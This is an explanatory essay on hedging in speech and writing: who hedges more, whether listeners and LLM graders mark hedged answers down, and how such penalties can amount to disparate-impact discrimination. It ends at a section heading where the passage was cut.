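# Hedged language, quality scores and discrimination by proxy

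## What is a hedge, and why would marking it down look neutral?

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a statement or marks it as less than certain, such as "perhaps", "I think" or "sort of". Everybody hedges, but some groups seem to do it more than others. People who judge interviews, essays or reports often take hedging as a sign of weak knowledge or poor communication. If they mark it down, they can give one group lower scores on average without considering who belongs to it. This matters more now that employers leave some of their screening to software.

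Suppose an interviewer asks a software engineer to describe a slow web page that they repaired. One candidate answers:

> The page took six seconds to load. The cause was a database query that read the whole customer table. I added an index, and the load time fell to under a second. An index is the first thing to try on a query like that.

Another candidate answers:

> The page was sort of slow, six seconds to load. It seemed that the cause was a database query that read the whole customer table. I added an index, and the load time fell to under a second. I think an index might be the first thing to try on a query like that.

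An index lets a database find rows without reading every one. Both candidates found the same fault, made the same repair and got the same result. The hedges in the second answer obscure very little. The candidate gives the exact number of seconds along with "sort of slow", and the diagnosis that follows "it seemed that" turned out to be right, since the repair worked.

### Kinds of hedge

The second answer has one example of each of the four kinds of hedge that *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) uses in its test answers for simulated job interviews. "I think" is a lexical hedge, like "I believe", "perhaps" and "possibly". "Might" is a modal hedge, like "could". "Sort of" is an approximator, like "kind of" and "relatively". "It seemed that" is an impersonal hedge, which leaves out the person doing the judging.

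An older classification, published in 1982 by the linguist Ellen Prince and her colleagues, sorts hedges by what they change. Approximators make the content of a claim less exact, while shields leave the content alone and change how committed the speaker is to it. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) gives Prince's example of a shield, "I think his feet were blue". In "his feet were sort of blue", the hedge would be an approximator, because the doubt would be about the colour. Some shields pass responsibility for the claim to someone else, as in "according to her estimates".

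The term comes from the linguist George Lakoff, who applied it in *Hedges* (1973) to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges. It is false that a robin is "sort of" a bird, because a robin is a bird without qualification, but it is true, or close to true, that a penguin is "sort of" a bird, because a penguin is a poor example of one. So a hedge can make a statement more accurate. It does so in one of the sample pairs that Kharchenko and colleagues published, about Big-O notation, which programmers use to state how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. In the plain answer, the notation describes the worst case. The hedged answer, that it "mainly" describes the worst case, is better because programmers also use the notation for average cases.

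Lakoff's broad list of hedges included "very", "technically" and "strictly speaking", which hardly anyone would now call tentative. Psychologists tend to study a wider group, called tentative language: hedges, disclaimers ("I'm no expert, but"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and, in some studies, intensifiers such as "really". Because the categories vary between studies, two figures for "hedging" may measure somewhat different things. Paige and colleagues, for example, counted tag questions as hedges, while Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, counted them separately.

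### What speakers use hedges for

Some hedges express real doubt. Paige and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which people tried to recall the answers to trivia questions and said how strongly they felt they knew each one. When the feeling was weak, they took longer, used more rising intonation and voiced more doubt. A later multiple-choice test on the same questions showed that the feeling was a fair guide to what they knew. A follow-up in 1995 found that listeners read these signals correctly, so an evaluator who hears uncertainty in a hedge is sometimes right.

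Other hedges are polite, or invite the listener to suggest a change. In one line of experiments, two people who could not see each other had to arrange matching sets of objects by talking. One speaker began with "a car, sort of silvery purple colored" and by the fifth round was saying "the purple car". The speaker first offered a description that the partner could amend, then dropped the hedge once they had settled on a name. In tutoring, where a blunt correction can embarrass, students solved problems more successfully when their peer tutors hedged. It would be odd to read those hedges as ignorance of the material.

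A single hedge often both expresses doubt and invites correction. When strangers watched a film clip and then had to agree on what happened in it, they hedged their contributions, presumably because they were unsure and wanted the others to correct them. Such hedging is very common. Paige and colleagues annotated recordings of people retelling a cartoon from memory and found at least one hedge in about a quarter of the 5,508 lines. The speakers hedged most when the story was new to both them and the listener, and least when they told it again to the same listener.

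It is not always possible to tell from the words alone why a speaker hedged, or even whether they hedged at all. In "I think it's a little odd", "I think" is usually a hedge. It may not be one in reply to "So what do *you* think?", because there the phrase simply echoes the question. Spoken stress helps to distinguish the two uses, but a written transcript loses it. Anyone who treats every "I think" as a sign of doubt will misread some speakers.

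### The shibboleth comparison

Researchers sometimes call hedging a shibboleth, a feature of speech that reveals which group a speaker belongs to and that people use, knowingly or not, to sort one another. The term comes from the biblical story in *Judges, Chapter 12* (USCCB), in which the men of Gilead hold the fords of the Jordan after a battle and make every fugitive who denies being an Ephraimite say "Shibboleth". Those who say "Sibboleth" reveal themselves as Ephraimites, and the Gileadites kill them.

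Part of this applies to hedging. The Hebrew word means "ear of grain" or "torrent of water", but the guards ignored its meaning and judged speakers by a small habit of speech. That habit was also hard to drop on demand. Van Koevering and Field similarly describe hedges and other features more common in women's language as largely unconscious and embedded in culture.

The rest of the comparison is looser. Unlike the Gileadites' test for Ephraimites, marking down hedges was not designed to identify women, and an evaluator who dislikes "I think" may never have connected it with sex. Hedging is also a poor guide to a speaker's sex, whereas pronunciation seems to have identified Ephraimites well. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews by Olof Arnell in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.32, so a transcript with 21 per thousand could come from either. The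 best-known claim of a link, the linguist Robin Lakoff's argument that hedging belongs to a powerless "women's language", also concerned a tendency, and Van Koevering and Field stress that the features they study are not exclusive to one gender.

Unlike the sound at the start of "shibboleth", which showed only where a man came from, a hedge sometimes carries information about what the speaker knows. This further difference causes most of the trouble.

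A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law forbids employers and others to use as a ground for certain decisions. A proxy is a different feature that correlates with a protected characteristic, as height does with sex. Hedging is a proxy in this loose sense because it correlates with such a characteristic, but formal definitions of *discrimination* by proxy require more than correlation.

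### Three links in a chain

The complaint against marking hedges down rests on three claims:

1. Groups differ in how much they hedge.
2. Evaluators give lower scores to hedged language.
3. The penalty is larger than anything hedging indicates about ability.

Let *d* be the difference between two groups in the average number of hedges per interview, *p* the points an evaluator deducts for each hedge, and *v* the points the evaluator should deduct, given what a hedge indicates about the speaker's ability. If the deduction is the same for every hedge, hedging creates a gap of *d* × *p* between the groups' average scores, and ability does not account for *d* × (*p* − *v*) of it. Suppose one group uses two more hedges per interview, and the evaluator deducts 0.1 points for each hedge when 0.04 would be fair. The gap is then 0.2 points, and ability does not account for 0.12 of them.

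If the first link fails, *d* is zero. The penalty may still be foolish and may still wrong the individuals who hedge, but neither group loses by it on average. If the second link fails, *p* is zero, and the groups still talk differently but their scores are unaffected. If the third link fails, *p* equals *v*. One group still scores lower, but the lower score reflects something true about the answers. A critic could reasonably object that the employer should have tested the ability directly, but that is a different objection.

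The formula assumes that a hedge means the same thing whoever uses it, which may not be true. If members of one group hedge mostly from doubt and members of another mostly from courtesy, *v* is high for the first group and close to zero for the second, so no single deduction is right for both. Kharchenko and colleagues hold that women's hedging reflects learned ways of communicating more than uncertainty. If they are right, even a moderate penalty would be too large for many women.

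The links also need different kinds of evidence. The obvious way to measure *p* is a matched-pair test, which scores two versions of the same text that differ only in the feature under study, like the two answers about the slow web page. This test provides little evidence about *v* because the experimenter writes the same knowledge into both answers, so it cannot show whether real applicants who hedge more know less. Finding that out requires comparing how much real people hedge with a separate measure of how well they do the work. Psychologists call this a question of validity, meaning how well a score predicts or measures what it is meant to.

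### Why the penalty looks neutral

An employer who took half a point off every woman's answer would obviously be discriminating. Taking half a point off every hedged answer looks neutral, because the rule mentions no group and an evaluator can apply it to an anonymous transcript. It also applies to every candidate, so a man who says "I think" loses half a point and a woman who doesn't hedge loses nothing. The rule is even-handed in this limited sense, and its defenders can fairly say so.

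There is seldom an explicit rule for marking down hedges. The deduction instead falls under an ordinary heading such as "clear communication", which few people would want to remove from a list of hiring criteria. For example, an experiment by Kharchenko and colleagues tested LLM graders, which are large language models (the kind of system that runs a chatbot) used to score or rank what people or other models have written or said. The researchers gave each model an interview question, an answer and a category such as problem solving, verbal communication or initiative, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 based on "clarity, relevance, and depth". The written scale referred to competency, guidance and good examples, but not to confidence, tone or sex.

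The models also had to give reasons, and these read like any examiner's comments. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the lowest mark to a candidate who would "try to take it constructively" when teammates gave feedback, and cited a lack of detail. That may well be a fair criticism of a one-sentence answer. But the researchers found a similar complaint in the models' closing remarks on 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 plain ones, so it hardly explains why the hedged candidates did worse. Praise for clarity differed more. Llama 3.3 70B, the least equitable model by the researchers' account, praised the clarity of 8 of the 11 plain interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. Command R+, the most equitable, praised the clarity of all 11 plain interviews and 8 of the hedged ones. These samples are small, but they show why a manager who reads one score sheet at a time would notice nothing wrong.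 Each comment is plausible on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the hedged and plain versions.

"Clear communication" also doesn't specify how much hedging is appropriate. Kharchenko and colleagues point out that scientists value hedges because a cautious claim leaves other scientists room to dispute it, whereas interviewers often take the same caution for uncertainty. A candidate who learned to hedge as a scientist can therefore lose marks for it in an interview.

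In American law, deducting half a point from women is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Deducting it from people who hedge may be disparate impact, which is harm that a neutral rule does disproportionately to a protected group. European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) adds that the harm in disparate impact must be unjustified and that it counts regardless of intent, so an evaluator who never considered sex could still be responsible for it. The requirement that the harm be unjustified roughly corresponds to the third link, though courts have their own tests for it.

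Barocas and Selbst (2016) concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that remedying this second kind of harm in automated decisions would require more than eliminating prejudice, and would mean rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. The US federal government has since changed its enforcement priorities. The employment discrimination statute has not changed, as the law firm Ogletree notes, and private plaintiffs and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact claims.

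## Who hedges more, and by how much?

The claim that women hedge more than men goes back to Robin Lakoff's 1973 article and 1975 book, *Language and Woman's Place*. Lakoff described a "women's language" with about a dozen features, including hedges, tag questions, intensifiers, rising intonation on plain statements, very polite requests and precise colour words such as "mauve". In her account, people ridicule a girl as unfeminine if she refuses to talk like this, and as unable to think clearly if she learns to.

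Lakoff had little data. As Núñez, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *"Women's Language" in Supreme Court Oral Arguments*, she relied on introspection and on what she had noticed about how women spoke. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it can't show how much women's speech differed from men's or rule out that she was describing a stereotype.

### Women's language or powerless language?

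The best-known reply came in 1980 from William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins, who argued that Lakoff had described the language of people without power. They drew on recordings of criminal trials made in Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) report that, in more than 150 hours of those recordings, poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to hedge, hesitate, say "sir" and "please", and turn statements into questions. Women did this more than men, but expert witnesses of both sexes and well-educated men in white-collar jobs did it relatively little. O'Barr and Atkins concluded that women spoke this way more often because they were more often in powerless positions.

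They illustrated the point with six witnesses. According to *A Theory of "Powerless Language"*, a summary on Georgetown University's website, a 68-year-old housewife and a male ambulance driver used many of Lakoff's features, unlike a female doctor and a policeman. Six people are too few to establish the theory. Conley and colleagues also say they did not exhaustively investigate which witnesses used the style. Because the style combines hedges with hesitations, polite forms and intensifiers, it is hard to know how much of the pattern was due to hedging.

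A later study, *Male and Female Witnesses' Speech in Swedish Criminal Trials* (Waara and Shaw, 2006), supported neither side. Waara and Shaw expected women and less educated witnesses to hedge more. They counted the Swedish equivalents of "I don't know", "I think", "maybe" and "I guess", and found no significant difference by sex, income or education. The only group whose general way of speaking stood out was some police officers the researchers had included by accident. They attributed this to the officers' experience of courtrooms.

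### What the meta-analysis found

By 2008 researchers had tested Lakoff's claims many times, with conflicting results. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) is a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 29 studies, with 39 independent samples and 3,502 participants. All the studies observed adults talking face to face, so the result does not cover writing or rely on people's reports of their own speech.

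Women used more tentative language than men, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). By convention, psychologists call a value between 0.2 and 0.5 small. This *d* is different from the *d* in the formula for the score gap, which is a count of hedges.

If tentativeness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, a *d* of 0.23 means the two curves overlap by about 91%. A randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. About 41% of men would be more tentative than the average woman. Leaper and Robnett give a lower overlap, 85% for a *d* of 0.2, because their measure divides the shared area by the total area the two curves cover.

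The figure for hedges alone is smaller, at 0.15 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.29), based on 12 tests with 1,799 participants. On the same assumptions, a random woman would hedge more than a random man only about 54% of the time. The averages were 0.23 for tag questions, 0.33 for expressions of uncertainty and 0.38 for intensifiers, although the differences between these categories were not statistically significant. Leaper and Robnett counted qualifiers such as "somewhat" among expressions of uncertainty, but many linguists would call them hedges, so the figure for hedges, broadly defined, could be a little above 0.15.

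A few extreme studies raise the overall average. It falls to 0.15 without the most extreme 10% of samples and to 0.12 without the most extreme 20%. Leaper and Robnett entered six studies as zero because those studies found no significant difference and published too little detail to calculate its size. Leaving them out raises the average to 0.27. Statistical checks suggested that unpublished studies were not distorting the result.

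The difference also varied with the setting:

| Setting with the larger difference | *d* | Setting with the smaller difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of 11 minutes or more | 0.37 | Conversations of 10 minutes or less | 0.19 |
| Undergraduates | 0.31 | Other adults | 0.10 |
| Research laboratories | 0.28 | Elsewhere | 0.09 |
| Groups | 0.43 | Pairs | 0.18 |

The contrast between groups and pairs fell just short of statistical significance. Every study of undergraduates took place in a laboratory, so nobody can tell whether the larger difference among students comes from their age or from the strangeness of being recorded. A job interview has features from both sides of the table. It usually takes place outside a laboratory and often involves only two people, which points to a small difference, but it may well last longer than ten minutes, which points to a larger one.

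Leaper and Robnett think that women's tentativeness reflects sensitivity to other people more than a lack of assertiveness. They reason that if women hedged because men dominate them, the gender difference should be larger when women talk to men. But the difference averaged 0.21 in mixed-sex conversations and 0.37 in same-sex ones, and these averages did not differ significantly.

This is weak evidence, because the same-sex figure comes from only five samples and 209 people, and its confidence interval includes zero. Another of their results fits the theory poorly. Before running the analysis, they predicted that the gender difference would be larger in pairs if it came from sensitivity, because pairs encourage intimacy, and larger in groups if it came from assertiveness, because groups encourage competition. It was larger in groups. They then suggested that people treat each other more equally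 in pairs, so differences in sensitivity might emerge in competitive settings. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The meta-analysis is better evidence that women are slightly more tentative on average than it is for any explanation of why.

### When the difference disappears or reverses

Changing the topic can reverse the difference between men and women. For *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* (2009), the UC Davis communication researcher Nicholas Palomares asked nearly 300 undergraduates to write emails on set topics to a named man or woman. Women were more tentative than men when explaining how to change a flat tyre, especially to a man, while men were more tentative than women when explaining how to buy make-up, especially to a woman. On neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant, the sexes did not differ.

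Palomares's explanation is that some topics make people think of themselves as men or women, and that they become tentative when the topic seems to belong to the other sex. The students may also have known less about those topics. One woman wrote that she thought people "start out by raising the whole car, or maybe just the one tire", which sounds like real uncertainty. But knowledge alone would not explain why the reader's sex mattered. A job interview about a subject many people consider male, such as software engineering, could produce a larger difference between men and women than an interview about something neutral.

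Awareness of gender also seems to matter in conversation. *Do women and men use language differently in spoken face-to-face interaction?* (Plug, Stommel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies published since 2001, mostly of conversations between two people, and found few robust differences of any kind. In one of the experiments, women used more tentative language than men after the researchers drew attention to the participants' gender. In another, women hedged more only in their second conversation with a stranger. A third found no difference in hedging, perhaps because each conversation lasted just three minutes.

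### Job interviews and large collections of speech

The interview figures that Kharchenko and colleagues cite, 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women and 20.32 for men, come from Olof Arnell's 2020 bachelor's thesis at Stockholm University, *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*. Arnell compared hedges, boosters (words that strengthen a claim), fillers, pauses and the length of speakers' turns in forty job interviews. Most of these features showed no statistically significant difference between men and women. Arnell suggested that the female interviewer may have encouraged less gendered speech, or that younger people may talk in less gendered ways.

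The hedging gap was probably not significant either. It was 1.78 hedges per thousand words, or about 9%, which amounts to three or four extra hedges in an interview where the candidate speaks 2,000 words. With twenty interviews of each sex, a difference normally has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, nearly three times the average in the meta-analysis. The gap would be that large only if hedging rates varied remarkably little among the men and among the women.

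Most studies in this field are too small to reliably detect a slight difference between women and men. A study needs roughly 300 women and 300 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.23, and about 700 of each to detect 0.15. The average sample in Leaper and Robnett's meta-analysis had 90 people. Even if women hedged slightly more than men everywhere, many studies this small would find no significant difference, and some would find that men hedged more.

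The gap also depends on the type of hedge. The women in Arnell's data used 10.95 lexical verbs such as "I think" per thousand words, against 6.96 for the men. The men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs, so the overall gap was less than half as large. An evaluator who dislikes "I think" but doesn't mind "might" or "probably" would therefore be reacting to the larger gap.

Núñez and colleagues avoided the problem of small samples by analysing transcripts of 6,063 US Supreme Court arguments from 1955 to 2024, with 66 million words and more than 8,800 speakers. Women hedged more than men, and also used more intensifiers, hesitations and very polite forms. The speakers were highly trained lawyers and judges, so lack of education is unlikely to explain the difference. But women spoke only 9% of the turns, and they spoke more in recent decades, when male advocates were also using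 more of these features. Unless a comparison accounts for the period, some of the change over time will look like a difference between the sexes. The researchers found the features by searching for word patterns, so the study gives little indication of what each hedge was for.

The choice of words to count can even reverse the result. Du (2021), in *A Corpus-based Gender Study of Hedges in Spoken British English*, counted 35 expressions in speech from the British National Corpus, a collection compiled in the early 1990s. Women used about 3.6% more of them than men. However, the list includes "always", "never", "very" and "can", which are often not hedges. For six clearer cases ("I think", "probably", "perhaps", "might", "sort of" and "kind of"), Du's figures add up to about 5,390 per million words for women and 5,630 for men, so men used about 4% more. Women and men used "I think", the phrase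 most associated with the complaint about hedging, at almost identical rates.

Topic may account for some of the difference. The linguist Hans-Jörg Schmid warns that topic strongly affects word choice and is very hard to control for in casual conversation. If men in the corpus talked more about politics or work and women more about people they knew, a difference in their hedging could come from the topic rather than the speaker's sex.

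### Writing

Evidence from writing gives even less support to the idea that women hedge more. *Gendered use of hedges in the discussion and conclusion sections* (Alhuqbani and Alhuqbani, 2025) examined research articles in applied linguistics by ten Saudi men and ten Saudi women. The men used 647 hedges and the women 583, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of nine earlier studies of writing that the paper reviews, five found more hedging by men, three found more by women and one found no difference. One of the three that favoured Lakoff's claim was among the larger studies, covering 130 single-author articles in applied linguistics. Most of the others are small, and the studies do not all count the same expressions.

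Academic writing is a special case because journals expect authors of both sexes to qualify their claims, which may leave less room for personal habit than an interview does. Still, these results and those for speech make it hard to accept Kharchenko and colleagues' view that hedging is a robust marker of gender across contexts and cultures. An employer who penalises hedges in written applications cannot be sure whether this will disadvantage women.

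### Class, rank and language background

The evidence on class is contradictory. In the North Carolina courtrooms, poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to use the style that includes hedging. In Du's British data, speakers from the highest social grade used the most hedges and speakers from the lowest used the fewest. This gap was about 23% among women and 15% among men, much larger than the gap between the sexes. Du's loose word list affects this comparison as well. The settings also differ, and a witness under questioning has reasons to be cautious or deferential that someone chatting at home does not.

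Rank does not predict hedging in any simple way either. Núñez and colleagues found that male Supreme Court Justices used more "women's language" than the male advocates who appeared before them, the opposite of what we would expect if people hedged mainly because they lacked power. Perhaps sounding tentative is less risky for a Justice than for an advocate, who has a case to win, or perhaps Justices soften hostile questions out of courtesy.

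There is little evidence here on how much hedging differs between cultures, though different politeness norms might lead to different rates. Leaper and Robnett could not test for ethnicity or culture because the studies they pooled varied too little. Plug and colleagues restricted their review to Germanic and Romance languages. The studies of Saudi, Iranian, Pakistani and Indonesian authors mostly compare men and women within one country, so they do not show whether one nationality hedges more than another.

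Hedging is difficult to compare across languages because they soften statements in different ways. Waara and Shaw translate the Swedish particle *väl* as "I guess" or "I suppose" and note that speakers often use it without much thought. A Swede who carried this habit into English could sound less certain than intended.

Studies usually find that second-language speakers hedge too little. Johansen (2020), in *Hedging in spoken conversations by Norwegian learners of English*, compared advanced learners with native speakers on ten common expressions, including "I think", "kind of" and "probably". Johansen describes hedging as difficult to master, and says learners tend to underuse it and many rely on a few expressions. A flat deduction for every hedge would then favour second-language speakers over native ones. But they could still lose marks if an evaluator particularly disliked a phrase they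 kept repeating.

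## Do human listeners and readers mark hedged speech down?

Listeners and readers usually mark hedged speech down, at least when a researcher asks them how competent, authoritative or believable the speaker is. It is much less clear that they mark women down more than men for the same words. People often confuse these two effects. A penalty on the style lowers every speaker's rating by the same amount per hedge, while a gendered penalty lowers a woman's rating more, or less, than a man's for the same words.

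The formula *d* × *p* covers only a penalty on the style itself, which is the same whoever hedges. In the earlier example, two extra hedges at 0.1 points each left one group 0.2 points behind. Suppose that group is women, who use 22 hedges per interview to men's 20. If the evaluator deducts 0.11 points for a woman's hedge and 0.1 for a man's, the gap grows to 0.42. If the evaluator deducts only 0.09 for a woman's hedge, women finish 0.02 points ahead. Because everybody hedges and the sexes differ only slightly in how often, a small difference in how evaluators treat women's hedges can matter more than the difference in frequency.

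### The same testimony in two styles

Conley and colleagues, who recorded trials in North Carolina, also ran the best-known experiment on how listeners react. They took real testimony from a woman who spoke in what they called the powerless style. Actors recorded it, then recorded it again without most of the hedges, hesitations, intensifiers and rising intonation. To illustrate the two styles, the researchers contrast "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" with "Twenty minutes". They made each version with a female witness and with a male witness, and the facts were the same on all four tapes.

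Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one tape. The case concerned a patient who had died after an ambulance and a car collided, and the witness was a friend who had been riding in the ambulance. The students rated the witness on a scale from −5 to +5:

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Truthful | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
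| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Both witnesses did worse on every question when they used the powerless style. Every difference reached statistical significance except the one for how convincing the woman was, which narrowly missed it.

Across the five questions, the woman lost 1.8 points on average and the man 1.6. This difference is not good evidence that the students were harder on her, because her powerless tape had more hesitations (73 against 51) and more intensifiers (35 against 31). The researchers toned his version down on purpose because they believed that a faithful copy of the original woman's speech would fall outside the normal range for a man.

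The students were also not jurors, and they gave their ratings alone, without deliberating. Still, the drops are large for a scale of this length, and they were not limited to women: the man's competence rating fell by 2.26 points.

### How much of the penalty is due to hedges?

Hedges were a small part of what the actors changed. The woman's powerless tape had 121 more of the listed features than her powerful one, and only 20 of those were hedges. The powerless tape also ran two minutes longer. The students may have been reacting mostly to "uh" and "um", which an employer reading a tidied transcript would not see.

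In 1984 the communication researchers James Bradac and Anthony Mulac identified hedges, hesitations and tag questions as the strongest markers of powerless speech. Lawrence Hosman, of the University of Southern Mississippi, then spent about two decades testing these features separately. Hosman and Wright's *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers in a simulated trial seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and few hesitations.

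*The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (Hosman, 1989) reports two further studies in which hedges, hesitations and intensifiers each affected how authoritative and sociable a speaker seemed. But only messages low in both hedges and hesitations differed significantly from a fully powerless message, so speakers who hesitate a lot may gain little from cutting only their hedges.

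Intensifiers do not belong with the other forms of powerless language. *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms* (Hosman and Siltanen, 2006) compared four types of message and found that listeners judged speakers who used intensifiers most favourably and those who hedged least favourably. This is the clearest sign that people penalise hedges in particular. An experiment that adds "very" and "definitely" to the powerless version could therefore understate how much the hedges lower ratings.

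The penalty for hedging also depends on the speaker's standing. Smith, Siltanen and Hosman's *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998) compared speakers at three levels of expertise and found that the effect of hedges on how authoritative they seemed varied with the level. Hesitations made experts less persuasive, but not speakers with little or moderate expertise. So a single value of *p* is a simplification even for one evaluator.

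### Does the argument suffer too?

A listener can think less of a speaker and still accept the argument. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002) reviewed earlier work in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition* and found only four experiments on persuasion. There was no detectable effect of style in one. Powerless speech was less persuasive in the other three, although in two of them the effect depended on the speaker's expertise or on the medium.

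In one experiment, 115 students read a speech in favour of a $100 rise in parking fees, with either strong or weak arguments. Some versions used a "powerless" style, with 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions. Style had a small direct effect on whether the students agreed, and some indirect effect through the thoughts they had while reading. The researchers had expected the effect of powerless speech to depend on the strength of the arguments and on how much the reader enjoyed thinking, but it did not.

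Even the small effect may be an overestimate, because some of the edits changed the claim. In the powerful version, a professor had found a link between fees and good facilities "in virtually every case". In the powerless version it was "in some cases". A student who found the powerless version less convincing was right to, because it reported weaker evidence. The speeches were also only about 320 words long, so they had nearly 50 powerless features per thousand words. Candidates in Arnell's real interviews used 20 to 22 hedges per thousand. The comparison is rough, since Arnell's figure leaves out "um" and tag questions, but experimenters do tend to use powerless features at a high rate.

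Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, found that powerless language affected attitudes to an imaginary electronics product, whether people read the message or watched it on video. The result for readers is relevant to written applications, although the powerless version also mixed hedges with hesitations, tag questions and excessive politeness.

### Carli's experiments and the double bind

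In all these studies, hedging at best did the speaker no harm. In *Gender, Language, and Influence* (1990), the psychologist Linda Carli found a case where it helped. She first observed pairs of people discussing a topic they disagreed on. Women were more tentative than men, but only when talking to men, a pattern that Leaper and Robnett did not find when they averaged many studies. The women who spoke tentatively changed men's minds more than the assertive women did, and changed women's minds less. Men were equally influential however they spoke.

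Conversations can't show that the language caused this, because tentative women might differ from assertive ones in other ways. Carli therefore played 120 people a recording of a man or a woman arguing that students should pay to use the college buses. The message was the same each time, but half the speakers delivered it tentatively. As in the conversations, men were more persuaded by the tentative woman, women were more persuaded by the assertive woman, and the man's style made no difference.

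The Independent reported Carli's finding that men saw assertive women as more competent than tentative women but less likeable. At the psychologists' meeting the newspaper was covering, Carli said, "It's not enough for women to be competent. They must also be warm." A man filling in a score sheet might therefore have given a tentative woman lower marks for competence even though she had persuaded him.

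Psychologists call this predicament a double bind. A woman has to sound confident to hold authority, but people may like her less when she does, because they expect women to be modest. Heilman (2001), in *Description and Prescription*, traced this dislike, known as backlash, to two parts of a stereotype. Beliefs about what women are like make people doubt that a woman is competent, and beliefs about how women ought to behave make people resent her when she proves that she is. Carli (2001) reviewed the research in *Gender and Social Influence* and concluded that women were at a particular disadvantage to men when they used dominant forms of communication.

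The tape experiment was small, given how much theory relies on it. If Carli divided the listeners evenly, only about fifteen men heard the tentative woman and about fifteen heard the assertive one.

### Later tests of the gendered penalty

Bongiorno, Bain and David repeated Carli's design in Australia and got the opposite result (*If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!*, 2014). They had 167 people read a speech on climate change by a fictional senator, under a man's or a woman's name. The tentative version added phrases such as "I think that", "you know" and "um". Readers liked the tentative woman less than the assertive woman, and were less inclined to agree with her. They also liked her less than the tentative man, who did about as well as the assertive man. Male and female readers reacted alike.

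Their other experiment was closer to Carli's. Sixty-six students heard a student advocate argue for a 25% rise in tuition fees. They again found the tentative woman less likeable and less persuasive than the assertive woman or the tentative man. They found the assertive woman more likeable than the assertive man, which is the reverse of backlash.

Bongiorno and colleagues think attitudes had changed since Carli's study, so that people now accept confident women and disapprove of hesitant ones. They add that this disapproval can easily seem fair, because leaders are expected to sound decisive and nobody notices that hesitant men escape it. The explanation is plausible, since women in Carli's study were already less persuaded by the tentative woman and only the men's reaction needed to change. But the experiments also differed in country and topic, and two of the four key tests only just reached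 statistical significance (p = 0.048).

The British Psychological Society raised another problem in a write-up. Four actors recorded the tuition speeches, and the two women's voices might have sounded particularly likeable or unlikeable in one of the styles. The researchers had checked that the individual actors did not differ in how forceful or warm they seemed, which partly answers this objection. The objection doesn't apply to the climate experiment, where people read a transcript.

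In *Gender, Language, and Social Influence*, Reid, Palomares and colleagues (2009) played 267 people a recording of a woman speaking either tentatively or assertively. They led some listeners to think of her as a woman and others to think of her as college-educated. Men were influenced more by the tentative version when they thought of her as a woman, and more by the assertive version when they thought of her as college-educated. Women's responses did not detectably depend on how she spoke or how they thought of her. If this is right, the same man could reward or punish the same hedges depending on how he is thinking of the speaker at the time.

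The most direct recent test, Manian and Sheth's *Follow My Lead* (2021), found no gendered penalty. The two economists assigned people an unseen male or female team leader who sent scripted advice in increasingly assertive language. Assertive language made people more likely to follow the advice, and it worked as well for female leaders as for male leaders. Participants had thought that other people would be less likely to follow the female leaders, according to Washington State University's *Study finds no gender discrimination when leaders use confident language* (2021).

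Assertiveness in that experiment meant unverifiable boasts, like "I have extremely strong problem-solving skills" in a cover letter. Leaving out "perhaps" is milder than that, so the study doesn't measure a penalty for hedging. It does show how a gender gap can arise without a gendered penalty. Women were less likely to choose the assertive messages, so people would follow women's advice less often even though they treated the same message alike from either sex. Manian and Sheth point out this mechanism, which is the same as *d* × *p*.

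The newer studies cast doubt on whether people penalize women for plain, confident speech, but they don't show that backlash has disappeared. Bongiorno and colleagues cite experiments in which people still punished women for seeming ruthless or domineering, or for beating a man at something masculine.

The evidence that people mark down a powerless style of speech is considerably better than the evidence that the penalty depends on the speaker's sex. Researchers have found since 1978 that both men and women seem less competent or authoritative when they speak this way, and Hosman's work ties part of that effect to hedges. Studies disagree about which sex is penalized more. The two bodies of work also measure different things. Carli and Bongiorno found that men could be tentative without being penalized, but they were measuring persuasion and liking. When Bongiorno and colleagues asked how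 dominant, forceful and confident a senator in their study seemed, tentative speech cut the rating from 6.5 to 3.4 out of 9, and the senator's sex made no significant difference. A mark for "clear communication" is probably closer to that kind of rating than to liking.

### Work that depends on other people

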